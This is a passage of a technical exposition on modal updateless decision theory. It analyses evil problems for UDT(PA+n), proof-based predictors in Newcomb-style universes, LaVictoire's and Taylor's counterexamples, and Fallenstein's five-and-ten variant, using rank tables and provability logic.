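The evil problem for UDT(PA+n) has two actions and two outcomes. As in the previous section, UDT(PA+n) takes action 2 at rank n+1 and action 1 at every other rank. It gets outcome 2 whatever it does, so the claim that action 1 leads to outcome 1 fails at rank n, and the same claim about action 2 fails at rank n+1. It then returns to action 1 for outcome 2. The problem rewards the opposite choice, so action 1 wins at rank n+1 and action 2 wins at every other rank. For n = 1, the first four versions of modal UDT behave as follows.

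| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| UDT(PA) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT(PA+1), the victim | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT(PA+2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| UDT(PA+3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As in the previous section's table, UDT(PA+k) gets the best outcome exactly when k > n. The outcome depends on its action at rank n+1, the only rank where action 2 loses.

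If k < n, the agent tried action 1 at rank k and lost. It then wins with action 2 from rank k+1 to rank n, and still takes action 2 at rank n+1, where it loses. Both claims that an action leads to the best outcome have now failed. The next claim is that action 1 leads to outcome 2, which was true when the agent took action 1 at rank k. So the agent goes back to action 1 and gets outcome 2 from then on. If k = n, the agent is the victim and loses by construction.

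If k > n, the agent is still taking action 1 at rank n+1. It moves to action 2 only after action 1 has lost at a later rank or at rank k itself. Action 2 wins at every rank from there on, so the agent has no reason to leave it.

The evil problems therefore form a strict hierarchy. UDT(PA+(k+1)) wins every problem in this family that UDT(PA+k) wins, and also wins the evil problem for UDT(PA+k).

Adding more actions does not raise the required proof strength. With q actions, the victim takes action 1 up to rank n, then actions 2, 3, ..., q at the next q−1 ranks, and then action 1 at every later rank. A version of modal UDT below the victim's level takes action 2 at rank n+1, as before, and loses. It then switches actions at the same ranks as the victim, and keeps losing, until both return to action 1. A version above the victim's level takes action 1 during these ranks, loses when the victim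 returns to action 1, and then wins with action 2. So UDT(PA+k) still wins exactly when k > n.

The problem's depth increases with the number of actions. The victim's last change of action comes at rank n+q, so describing it takes formulas of depth at least n+q. Proving the whole table takes PA+(n+q), but PA+(n+1) is enough to win. With ten actions, the depth bound therefore overestimates the proof strength needed to win by nine levels.

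### When a stronger search does worse

On the evil problems, every increase in strength either helps or makes no difference. That is not true of fair problems in general. Let action 1 lead to the best outcome if ¬□ᵐ⊥ is true, and let action 2 do so otherwise:

P₁ = (a₁ ∧ ¬□ᵐ⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □ᵐ⊥), P₂ = ¬P₁.

For m = 2, this is the problem from the previous section, on which UDT(PA) and UDT(PA+2) win but UDT(PA+1) loses. The case m = 3 shows the general pattern.

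| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT(PA) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, by default |
| UDT(PA+1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, by default |
| UDT(PA+2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| UDT(PA+3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every m ≥ 1, UDT(PA+k) wins if k ≥ m, loses if k = m−1, and wins if k < m−1.

If k ≥ m, action 1 wins at rank k and at every rank after it, so the agent keeps to it.

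If k = m−1, action 1 loses at rank m−1 and action 2 loses at rank m, so neither action guarantees the best outcome. At rank m+1 the agent takes action 1 because of the claim that action 1 leads to outcome 2, but it gets outcome 1, so this claim fails too. The remaining claim, that action 2 leads to outcome 2, has been true every time the agent took action 2. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome.

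If k < m−1, the agent takes action 2 at rank k+1, which is below m, and gets the best outcome. So the claim that action 2 leads to outcome 2 fails too. By rank m+2 all four claims have failed, and the agent takes its default action, which happens to be the right one.

As in the case m = 2, UDT(PA+(m−1)) acts on the only proof it has, while the weaker versions prove nothing and win only because the default action happens to be the right one. If the default were action 2, every version below PA+m would lose.

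Fallenstein gave a different account of the case m = 1, where the problem rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. On that account, UDT(PA) cannot prove where any action leads and falls back on its default, which might be the wrong action. If this were right, the version with action 1 as its default would win. According to the ranks it loses:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and up |
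|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT(PA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The agent never uses the default. It takes action 2 only after a failed search, so PA proves that action 2 implies consistency and therefore leads to outcome 2. The agent finds this proof, finds none about action 1, and takes action 2. Fallenstein's broader point, that PA is too weak to prove what each action leads to here, still holds for action 1.

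Swapping the two action numbers makes the problem easy for every version of modal UDT. Let action 2 be the winner if ¬□ᵐ⊥ is true, and action 1 otherwise. If k < m, UDT(PA+k) takes action 1 and wins at every rank from k to m−1. At rank m it still takes action 1 and loses. It has not yet taken action 2, so the claim that action 2 leads to the best outcome still stands, and from rank m+1 on that claim is true. If k ≥ m, action 1 loses at rank k, and the agent switches to action 2 immediately. So PA is enough for any m, although the problem's depth is m. The gap between the depth bound and the proof strength actually required can therefore be arbitrarily large.

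Together, these families rule out any ranking of the versions of modal UDT by which fair problems they win, because for any levels k < l, UDT(PA+k) and UDT(PA+l) each win a problem that the other loses. UDT(PA+l) wins the evil problem for UDT(PA+k), and UDT(PA+k) loses it. On the problem that rewards action 1 if ¬□ˡ⁺¹⊥ is true, UDT(PA+k) wins and UDT(PA+l) loses, because l is exactly one level too low and k is lower still.

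### Agents that choose their own strength

Since no fixed n is enough for every problem, an obvious remedy is to let the agent choose n after seeing the problem. As the previous section described, a program that counts the nested boxes in a problem's formulas and then searches at that depth is optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. It often searches in a much stronger system than it needs:

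| Problem | Depth, and so the level the program uses | Lowest level from which modal UDT always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's universe with ¬□ᵐ⊥ | m | m |
| The same, with the safe action first | m | m−1 |
| Evil problem for UDT(PA+n), q actions | n+q | n+1 |
| Action 1 wins if ¬□ᵐ⊥, otherwise action 2 | m | m |
| The same, with the action numbers swapped | m | 0 |

The excess strength does no harm, because modal UDT wins at every level from the depth up. Trying to use less would be riskier, because on the fourth problem in the table, a program that went one level below the depth would lose.

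A program that can read the problem's formulas hardly needs a proof search. It can compute the true table by evaluating the formulas for each constant agent at a rank equal to the problem's depth, then take the best action. This calculation always finishes and needs no halting oracle. Modal UDT cannot use this method because it receives only the finished universe, in which its own action is already part of the formulas.

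Modal UDT searching in PA+ω is also optimal on this whole class of problems, without having to determine n. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of PA+ω is a theorem of PA+n for some n.

The impossibility theorem confirms that neither agent is a modal decision theory, because each would otherwise have an evil problem within the class.

The escalating agent in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* is a modal decision theory, and it gains less. It moves up one level each time a search fails, so its later searches can use the consistency of the earlier systems. Suppose it starts in PA+k and faces Eisenstat's universe with ¬□ᵐ⊥, with the risky action first in its search order. If k ≥ m, the first search succeeds and the agent gets 10. If k < m, the agent fails to find a proof that action 1 yields 10. It then moves to PA+(k+1), but searches there for a proof that action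 2 yields 10. It never retries action 1 in a stronger system, so it gets 5. Its threshold is m, the same as for UDT(PA+k).

### Problems outside the modal language

Ordinary arithmetic can describe both of the agents that escape every evil modal problem, although GL cannot. It can also express the consistency of PA+ω, a claim from Barasz and colleagues which no PA+n decides.

Put this claim into Eisenstat's universe. Action 1 now pays 10 if PA+ω is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 pays 5. The outcome still depends only on the action, and since PA+ω is consistent, action 1 is still the better choice. UDT(PA+n) gets only 5, whatever n is:

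1. Suppose PA+n proves "if I take action 1, I get 10". This is the first claim that the agent tests, so it takes action 1.
2. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it proves that the agent takes action 1. PA+n therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA+ω is consistent.
3. If PA+ω is consistent, so is PA+n, because its axioms are among those of PA+ω. So PA+n proves its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent system.
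4. The first search therefore fails. The searches for "action 2 pays 10" and "action 1 pays 5" also fail, because the agent would act on such a proof and make it false. The agent then finds that action 2 pays 5 and takes it.

The optimality theorem in the form "some n is high enough" therefore no longer holds once problems can mention PA+ω. The same four steps work with PA+ω in place of PA+n, so UDT(PA+ω) also gets 5. To earn 10, an agent would have to add the consistency of PA+ω as a further axiom. One could then defeat that stronger agent with a payoff that depends on the consistency of its own system.

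The program that counts boxes is not defined on this problem, because the claim about PA+ω is not a formula of GL. Suppose someone extends the program to return an action on every problem stated in arithmetic, using any rule for choosing a proof system. If arithmetic can describe the extended program, the diagonal lemma gives an evil problem for it. That problem is still fair, because the program's action on it is fixed, and some constant agent does better on it than the program.

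Logicians have developed modal languages that reach further along the sequence of theories PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... than GL does, but none is a ready replacement for GL. This sequence is the start of a Turing progression, which keeps adding consistency statements and can continue past every finite stage. *The logic of Turing progressions* (2016) introduces modalities indexed by ordinals, the numbers that count these stages, so that a formula can denote a theory in the progression directly. However, its formulas contain neither disjunction nor implication, and modal UDT searches for proofs of implications. Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLB adds a second provability operator to GL and keeps the usual connectives. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no class of possible-worlds frames corresponds to GLB, so the calculation by ranks would not carry over as it stands.

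## Rewards for being predicted

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent, so the universe's formulas contain the agent's action directly. Another kind of predictor reads the agent's source code and searches for a proof of what the agent will do. Its prediction is written as □a₁, "PA proves that the agent takes action 1", instead of Slepnev's a₁. The optimality theorem does not cover problems with such predictors, and on some of them no proof system is strong enough.

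### Two universes that no theory wins together

Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of Barasz and colleagues, worked out a very simple example with Herreshoff. It consists of two universes, each with two actions and two outcomes:

- Universe 1: P₁ = □a₁, P₂ = ¬□a₁.
- Universe 2: P₁ = □a₂, P₂ = ¬□a₂.

Universe 1 gives the best outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Universe 2 gives it exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 2, which is the same as proving that it does not take action 1. A constant agent can get the best outcome in either universe alone. The agent that always takes action 1 gets it in universe 1, because PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the agent that always takes action 2 gets it in universe 2 for the same reason.

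No modal decision theory wins both. Let T be any modal decision theory:

1. T's formulas use the outcome variables only inside boxes. At rank 0 every boxed formula is true, whatever is inside the box, so T takes the same action at rank 0 in both universes.
2. Suppose that this is action 1. Then in universe 2, "T takes action 2" is false at rank 0.
3. PA proves only what holds at every rank, so PA does not prove that T takes action 2, and T loses universe 2.
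4. If T takes action 2 at rank 0, it loses universe 1 for the same reason.

LaVictoire's own proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of ranks. By step 1, PA proves that if T acts differently in the two universes, then PA is consistent. T wins in both only if PA proves that T takes action 1 in universe 1 and action 2 in universe 2. PA would then prove that T acts differently in them, and therefore prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

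This is a stronger failure than losing on an evil problem. LaVictoire's two universes are fixed in advance, and every modal decision theory loses at least one of them. An evil problem depends on the theory it punishes, and for any finite list of fair problems, some version of modal UDT wins them all, since one can take the largest n₀ on the list.

No modal decision theory can read the universe's formulas, but a program that can read them wins both easily. It takes action 1 if it finds □a₁ in the formulas and action 2 if it finds □a₂, and PA can check by direct computation that it does so.

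With action 1 first in its search, modal UDT wins universe 1 and loses universe 2. In universe 2 it behaves as follows.

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action UDT(PA) takes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| □A₂: does PA prove that it takes action 2? | true | false | false | false |
| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

UDT(PA) takes action 2, the action that universe 2 is meant to reward, but it gets only the second-best outcome. The best outcome requires a proof in PA that the agent takes action 2, and PA+2 proves this but PA does not. Strengthening the agent's proof search does not help, because every UDT(PA+n) takes action 1 at rank 0.

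### Where the optimality proof breaks

The optimality theorem assumes that the problem is provably extensional. Universe 2 lacks this property for the same reason as universe 1, the earlier example. UDT(PA) and the constant agent for action 2 both take action 2 in universe 2, but PA does not prove that they agree, and only the constant agent wins. The universe therefore has no table with one outcome per action, so the theorem's proof has no true table to add as an axiom.

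LaVictoire described the theorem's fair problems as games with only one real player, in which the agent proves things about the universe and the universe only runs the agent. If a universe contains a second agent that proves things about the first, the first agent's action appears inside the second agent's boxes. FairBot is such a second agent. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

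Newcomb's problem shows how badly modal UDT can do against such a predictor. Let the predictor put 1,000,000 in the second box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes only that box. The first box holds 1,000. There are now four possible payoffs, because the prediction and the action can differ:

| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the second box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
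| Agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that always takes one box gets 1,000,000. No agent can get 1,001,000, because PA would have to prove something false about it. With one-boxing as action 1, the ranks give the following results for UDT(PA).

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes taken | one | both | both | one | one |
| Second box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
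| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes only the second box and finds it empty. By rank 4 it has received two different payoffs for each action, so no claim of the form "this action yields this payoff" is true at every lower rank. All its searches fail, so it takes one box, its default action. PA does not prove that the agent will take one box, because the agent takes both boxes at ranks 1 and 2.

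Every UDT(PA+n) gets 0 here too, because the same pattern starts n ranks later. If the search tries two-boxing first, UDT(PA) still gets 0 and all the stronger versions get 1,000. With Slepnev's predictor, which runs the agent, the same algorithm gets 1,000,000.

A prisoner's dilemma against FairBot has the same structure. Cooperating corresponds to one-boxing, and FairBot's cooperation to the full box. The ranks are also the same, so modal UDT cooperates while FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code is analogous to Newcomb's problem.

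LaVictoire's pair also describes two opponents in this game: FairBot, and an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. The modal agents that Barasz and colleagues study act only on what is provable about their opponents, so at rank 0 each of them behaves the same way against everyone. None of them can get both of these opponents to cooperate. This is one of several obstacles to defining a best modal agent. Barasz and colleagues compare the difficulty to earlier impossibility results by Anderlini and Canning for Turing machines that read each other's code.

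LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because of such cases. Updateless decision theory is supposed to do well when others predict the agent, but this formal version does not.

### A predictor stronger than the agent

In these examples the predictor searches for proofs in PA, which is often too weak to prove what the agent does. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a post by Jessica Taylor, examines whether a much stronger predictor would correctly predict an agent called escalating modal UDT, and whether the agent would then do well.

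This agent, described earlier, tries the same claims in the same order as modal UDT, but moves to the next stronger proof system each time a search fails. It runs its first search in PA+1, its second in PA+2, and so on.

In Newcomb's problem with the proof-based predictor, the escalating agent does slightly better than modal UDT with the same search order. It takes both boxes and gets 1,000, while modal UDT gets 0. The escalating agent's sixth search, in PA+6, looks for a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,000. The search succeeds because a proof in PA+6 doesn't have to account for the low ranks where the second box appears to be full.

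LaVictoire made a conjecture about this agent. Let m be larger than the number of searches the agent makes, and let the universe's payoff be a simple function of two things: what the agent does, and, for each action, whether PA+m proves that the agent takes it. The conjecture has two parts:

1. The predictor is correct: if the agent takes action a, then PA+m proves that it takes action a.
2. The agent takes the action that would pay best if the predictor is correct, meaning the action a with the highest payoff when the agent takes a and PA+m proves that it does.

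Taylor refuted both parts, using a separate universe for each. In both universes m is 100, action 2 always pays 5, and action 1 pays either 10 or 0. Write Q for the prediction "PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2". In modal form,

Q = □(¬□¹⁰⁰⊥ → a₂).

**A bonus for surprising the predictor.** In the universe that refutes part 1, action 1 pays 10 if the predictor wrongly expects action 2, and 0 otherwise:

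P₁ = a₁ ∧ Q, P₂ = a₂, P₃ = a₁ ∧ ¬Q,

where outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. The agent makes four searches:

1. *Does action 1 yield 10?* If PA+1 proved this, the agent would take action 1 and really get 10. But then PA+100 would prove that the agent takes action 2, which would be false. PA+100 proves only truths, so the search fails.
2. *Does action 2 yield 10?* If PA+2 proved this, the agent would take action 2 and get 5, so PA+2 would have proved something false. The search fails.
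3. *Does action 1 yield 5?* This search, in PA+3, fails because action 1 never pays 5.
4. *Does action 2 yield 5?* This follows from the definition of the universe, so the agent takes action 2.

The agent gets 5, the most any agent can get here. But PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes action 2. Taylor shows this with a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent. In that model, PA proves the inconsistency, and hence that PA+100 proves everything, including "the agent takes action 2". So in the model PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, the agent's first search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1. Every theorem of PA+100 is true in this model, so "the agent takes action 2" is not a theorem.

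Taylor's model corresponds to rank 100. The ranks also show how much strength a correct prediction would take:

| | Ranks 0 to 100 | Rank 101 | Rank 102 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: does PA+100 prove action 2? | true | false | false |
| Action taken | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff | 10 | 0 | 5 |

PA+102 is the weakest system PA+n that proves that the agent takes action 2. If the universe is given a PA+102 predictor, Q changes too, and a correct prediction then requires PA+104. In this universe, a predictor in PA+m is always two levels too weak to predict the action.

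**A penalty for surprising the predictor.** In the universe that refutes part 2, Taylor swaps the payoffs of action 1:

P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬Q, P₂ = a₂, P₃ = a₁ ∧ Q.

If the predictor is correct, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, so by the conjecture the agent should take action 1, but it takes action 2. The agent first searches for a proof that action 1 yields 10, and this search fails for much the same reason as in Eisenstat's universe. If PA+1 had such a proof, it would also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. That payoff requires that PA+100 does not prove "the agent takes action 2". Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA+1 would then prove that PA+100 is consistent, and hence that PA+1 itself is consistent.

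The other three searches go as before, and the agent takes action 2 for 5. This time the predictor is correct:

| | Ranks 0 and 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent takes action 2 at every rank from 4 on, so PA+4 already proves that it does, and PA+100 does too.

Every agent that takes action 1, such as the constant agent, gets 10 in this universe, because PA+100 proves only true statements and so never predicts that the agent will take action 2. The escalating agent cannot prove that the predictor is reliable in this way. One commenter suggested that success on such problems depends on the agent trusting the predictor's predictions about it, and that an agent reasoning in PA cannot know that a proof-based predictor is sound about the agent's actions.

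If action 1 comes first in the search, an agent can make up for this by using a stronger system than the predictor. UDT(PA+n) gets 10 when n is at least 101, and 5 otherwise. With n that large, the agent takes action 1 at every rank up to n, including rank 100, so Q is already false at the first rank its search takes into account. PA even proves that the agent takes action 1. If action 2 comes first, no n is large enough. The agent takes action 2 at every rank up to n and first tries action 1 at rank n+1. Q is still true there, so the agent gets 0 from action 1 and returns to action 2.

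### Predictors with uncomputable axioms

Taylor suggests a predictor that uses PA plus all true Π₁ sentences to predict modal UDT reliably. A Π₁ sentence is a claim that every number passes a given test a computer can carry out. "No number codes a PA proof of ⊥" is a true Π₁ sentence, so this predictor's axioms include the consistency of PA and, likewise, of every PA+n.

Such a predictor can determine how each of the agent's searches ends. If a search succeeds, PA can verify the proof it found. If it fails, "no number codes such a proof" is a true Π₁ sentence and therefore one of the predictor's axioms. The agent's action depends only on which searches succeed, so the predictor can always prove what the agent does. This works even if the universe's payoffs depend on the prediction, since the agent still makes a few ordinary proof searches.

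The drawback is that no computer program can list the axioms. GL's box cannot express what such a system proves, so the predictor does not belong to any modal decision problem.

The stronger predictor makes part 1 of the conjecture true, but part 2 still fails. If this predictor replaces PA+100 in the penalty universe, the first search can again succeed only if PA+1 proves that the predictor's system is consistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that this sentence is among the predictor's axioms. If it also proved the predictor's system consistent, it would again prove its own consistency, so the search fails. The agent still gets 5, although the predictor is now right about every agent of this kind.

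### LaVictoire's pair with PA+100

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asks whether LaVictoire's result still holds if his two universes use PA+100 instead of PA. His proof by incompleteness would not work as it stands, because it relied on PA not proving its own consistency, but PA+100 proves that PA is consistent.

The commenter then calls the question trivial, saying that an agent can win in both universes by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also considers N actions, each with a separate problem "which rewards you iff PA+M proves you take that action", and conjectures that some decision theory wins all N problems if and only if M ≥ N−1.

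Read literally, this is wrong. With two actions, the universes are

- Universe 1: P₁ = □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a₁), P₂ = ¬P₁.
- Universe 2: P₁ = □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a₂), P₂ = ¬P₁.

Whether PA+M proves a statement at a given rank depends only on the lower ranks that are at least M. Ranks 0 to M have no such ranks below them, so P₁ is true at all of them in both universes, whatever the agent does. A modal decision theory's action at a rank depends only on the outcomes at lower ranks, so the theory takes the same action in both universes at every rank up to M. It must take action 1 at rank M to win universe 1 and action 2 at rank M to win universe 2, so it cannot win both for any M.

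The proof by incompleteness can also be repaired. Since T takes the same action in both universes at ranks 0 to 100, PA proves that if T acts differently in them, then PA+100 is consistent. Winning both universes would therefore require PA+100 to prove its own consistency.

The comment's claim is correct if each universe also requires the action itself, as in

P₁ = a₂ ∧ □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a₂)

for universe 2, and likewise for universe 1. This extra condition does not change which agents really win, because PA+M proves only truths, so an agent that it proves takes action 2 does take action 2. But it changes the outcomes at low ranks, where the agent can now detect whether it has taken the right action.

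Take the agent that the comment proposes, in the form "take action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise". In universe 2 with M = 1, the two versions of the reward give different results:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the proof alone: action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for the proof alone: outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for proof and action: action | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
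| Reward for proof and action: outcome | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the proof, the agent gets the best outcome at ranks 0 and 1 despite taking the wrong action. It switches to action 2 at rank 3, too late for PA+1 to prove that it does. If the reward also requires the action itself, the agent gets the second-best outcome at rank 0 and switches at rank 1. Rank 0 doesn't affect what PA+1 can prove, so PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2. The agent also wins universe 1, since it takes action 1 there at every rank.

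The bound M ≥ N−1 also holds for this version. At rank 0 a theory takes the same action in all N universes, and that action is right in only one of them. The other N−1 universes still look alike, so at rank 1 the theory takes the same action in all of those, which is right in at most one. Each further rank separates at most one more universe from the rest, so at rank M the theory takes at most M+1 different actions. Winning in all N universes requires N different actions at that rank, so M+1 ≥ N.

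An agent can reach this bound by searching for a proof that the best outcome occurs, first in PA, then in PA+1, and so on up to PA+(N−2). If it first finds a proof in PA+j, it takes action j+1. If it finds none, it takes action N. In the universe for action i, this agent goes through the actions in order, reaches action i at rank i−1, and takes it at every higher rank. If M is at least N−1, then for each i, PA+M proves that the agent takes action i in the universe for action i.

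Modal UDT also wins both two-action universes of this kind, but only if its proof system is weaker than the predictor's. UDT(PA+n) takes action 1 up to rank n and first tries action 2 at rank n+1. If n is less than M, it has switched to action 2 by rank M, so PA+M proves that it takes action 2, and it wins universe 2. If n is M or more, it is still taking action 1 at rank M and loses universe 2. With M = 100, winning both universes requires n to be at most 99, but UDT(PA+n) gets 10 in Taylor's penalty universe only if n is at least 101, so no version of modal UDT gets the best outcome in all three.

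## A five-and-ten problem with a provability clause

In the universes with proof-based predictors, two agents can take the same action and still get different outcomes. Fallenstein devised a problem that also depends on what PA proves about the agent, but gives all agents that take the same action the same outcome. UDT(PA) still chooses the wrong action, because PA proves a misleading claim about the right action.

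Fallenstein's problem is a variant of the five-and-ten problem, the main example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). In the ordinary version, an agent without a chicken rule can take five dollars instead of ten because of a spurious proof that taking the ten would pay nothing, and more thinking does not remove the error. Modal UDT avoids the error because its search order works as an implicit chicken rule, which Fallenstein's variant exploits.

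In the variant, action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. With 10, 5 and 0 as outcomes 1, 2 and 3, the formulas are

P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, P₂ = a₂, P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

Modal logicians abbreviate ¬□¬a₁ as ◊a₁ and read it as "a₁ is possible". On this reading, action 1 yields 10 if it was possible for the agent to take it.

No agent actually gets 0. If an agent takes action 1, the sentence "the agent does not take action 1" is false, so PA, which proves only truths, does not prove it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, and action 1 is the better choice.

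### Why UDT(PA) takes the five

Let A and U be the actions and outcomes of UDT(PA) on this problem. Fallenstein shows that PA proves

A₁ → □¬A₁,

or "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive this claim from the assumption that PA proves it. Reason inside PA:

1. Assume □(A₁→□¬A₁). Since U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁, it follows that □(A₁→U₃).
2. Assume also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 pays 5, so the search stops at that test or earlier. The agent can therefore have taken action 1 only because PA proves A₁→U₁ or A₁→U₂.
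3. PA then proves two incompatible payoffs for action 1: 0, and either 10 or 5. So PA proves ¬A₁.

If the agent really took action 1, PA would therefore have proved something false. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The ranks give the same answer:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬A₁: does PA prove that it does not take action 1? | true | false | false |
| Action UDT(PA) takes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
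| Payoff | 0 | 5 | 5 |

UDT(PA) judges action 1 by the models of PA in which it takes that action, which are the models of rank 0. In these models PA counts as inconsistent, and therefore as proving that the agent does not take action 1. The implicit chicken rule makes the agent take action 1 in some models, but only in models that meet the condition for the penalty. The payoff of 0 is correct for those models but wrong for the ordinary numbers. An explicit chicken rule leads to the same actions at the same ranks.

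Eisenstat's objection in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* applies to step 2, the inference from the action back to the search that caused it.

### Whether a stronger proof system helps

Fallenstein made two conflicting statements about stronger systems. One was that modal UDT also fails on this problem with a proof system stronger than PA. The other was that the proof covers only PA, and that a stronger version of the agent needs a problem adapted to it. With the actions numbered as above, the second statement is right, because UDT(PA+1) gets 10:

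| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action UDT(PA+1) takes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The search in PA+1 excludes rank 0. At rank 1, □¬A₁ is false because the agent took action 1 at rank 0, so action 1 yields 10. The same holds for every UDT(PA+n) with n ≥ 1. Fallenstein's proof fails at step 3 because the two incompatible payoffs would show only that PA+1 proves ¬A₁, while the penalty applies only if PA proves it.

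The first statement is true if the safe action comes first in the search. At the first rank where any agent takes the risky action, that action yields 0, because the agent did something else at every lower rank. When the risky action comes first in the search, the agent gets this 0 at rank 0, and only UDT(PA) takes that rank into account. When the safe action comes first, UDT(PA+n) takes the safe action through rank n and first takes the risky action at rank n+1. It gets 0 there, then takes the safe action at every later rank. So every version of modal UDT gets 5, however strong its proof system. In Eisenstat's universe, by contrast, putting the safe action first made the problem easier, and PA was enough.

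To defeat UDT(PA+n) with the risky action first, replace □¬a₁ in the problem by

□(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬a₁),

which means that PA+n proves that the agent does not take action 1. This condition holds at every rank up to n, whatever the agent does, so action 1 pays 0 at those ranks. UDT(PA+k) then gets 10 exactly when k > n:

- If k ≤ n, the agent gets 0 from action 1 at rank k, and takes action 2 at every higher rank.
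- If k > n, the agent takes action 1 at every rank up to k, including rank n. So the condition is false at rank k, action 1 pays 10 there, and the agent never leaves it.

### Fair in fact but not provably

Fallenstein suspected that the original problem was not provably extensional but had not tried to prove it. Two agents are enough to confirm this. The agent (⊤, ⊥) always takes action 1, and the agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) takes action 1 exactly if PA is consistent. Both in fact take action 1 and get 10.

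For the first agent, the formula for outcome 1 simplifies to ¬□⊥. For the second it is ¬□⊥ ∧ ¬□□⊥, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥. If GL proved the fairness condition, it would therefore prove

¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥,

or "if PA is consistent, so is PA+1". This is true, but it fails at rank 1, so GL does not prove it. At rank 1 both agents take action 1. The second agent took action 2 at rank 0, so it gets 0 at rank 1 while the first gets 10.

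The fairness condition is false for some agents in LaVictoire's two universes, but here it is true for all agents, since PA never proves a falsehood about what an agent does. However, GL cannot prove the condition, and the optimality theorem requires that proof. The true table for this problem gives 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and PA+1 proves both entries for the constant agents. When the safe action comes first, UDT(PA+1) still fails because it cannot prove that the entry for action 1 applies to itself.

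### Physical and logical counterfactuals

The claim that UDT(PA) chose wrongly can mean either that a different agent would have done better in the same problem (a physical counterfactual) or that UDT(PA) itself would have done better if it had acted differently (a logical counterfactual).

*Third-person counterfactuals* separately distinguishes the first-person counterfactuals an agent uses to decide what to do from the third-person ones used to judge whether another agent should have acted differently. Modal UDT uses first-person logical counterfactuals, since it chooses by considering what follows from its own possible actions. Its optimality is defined by third-person physical counterfactuals, because the theorem is about whether any other agent does better.

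Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares considered both physical and logical counterfactuals on the first morning of Easwaran's visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They chose physical counterfactuals because they seemed easier to reason about, and very soon had the first version of the theorem. But Fallenstein thought logical counterfactuals were closer to what really matters.

Soares had tried to turn modal UDT's reasoning into a third-person test. His algorithm GlobalUDT, in *A different angle on UDT*, takes a description of any agent and its environment and searches for the best action available to that agent. It gives bad advice about the agent that always picks the lowest of three actions, because PA proves that the agent does not take the other two. Soares added that a version based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would also give bad advice to a UDT agent based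 on PA. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove which actions that agent does not take.

Fallenstein's definition adds a check for this. Let A be an agent's actions and U the outcomes in its universe. Action i **leads to** outcome j if

- GL proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ, and
- GL does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

There are three possible results for each action, and the ranks at which the agent takes the action determine which one applies.

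| Ranks at which the agent takes the action | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Not enough counterfactuals": PA refutes the action and proves every outcome for it |
| At least one, always with the same outcome | The action leads to that outcome |
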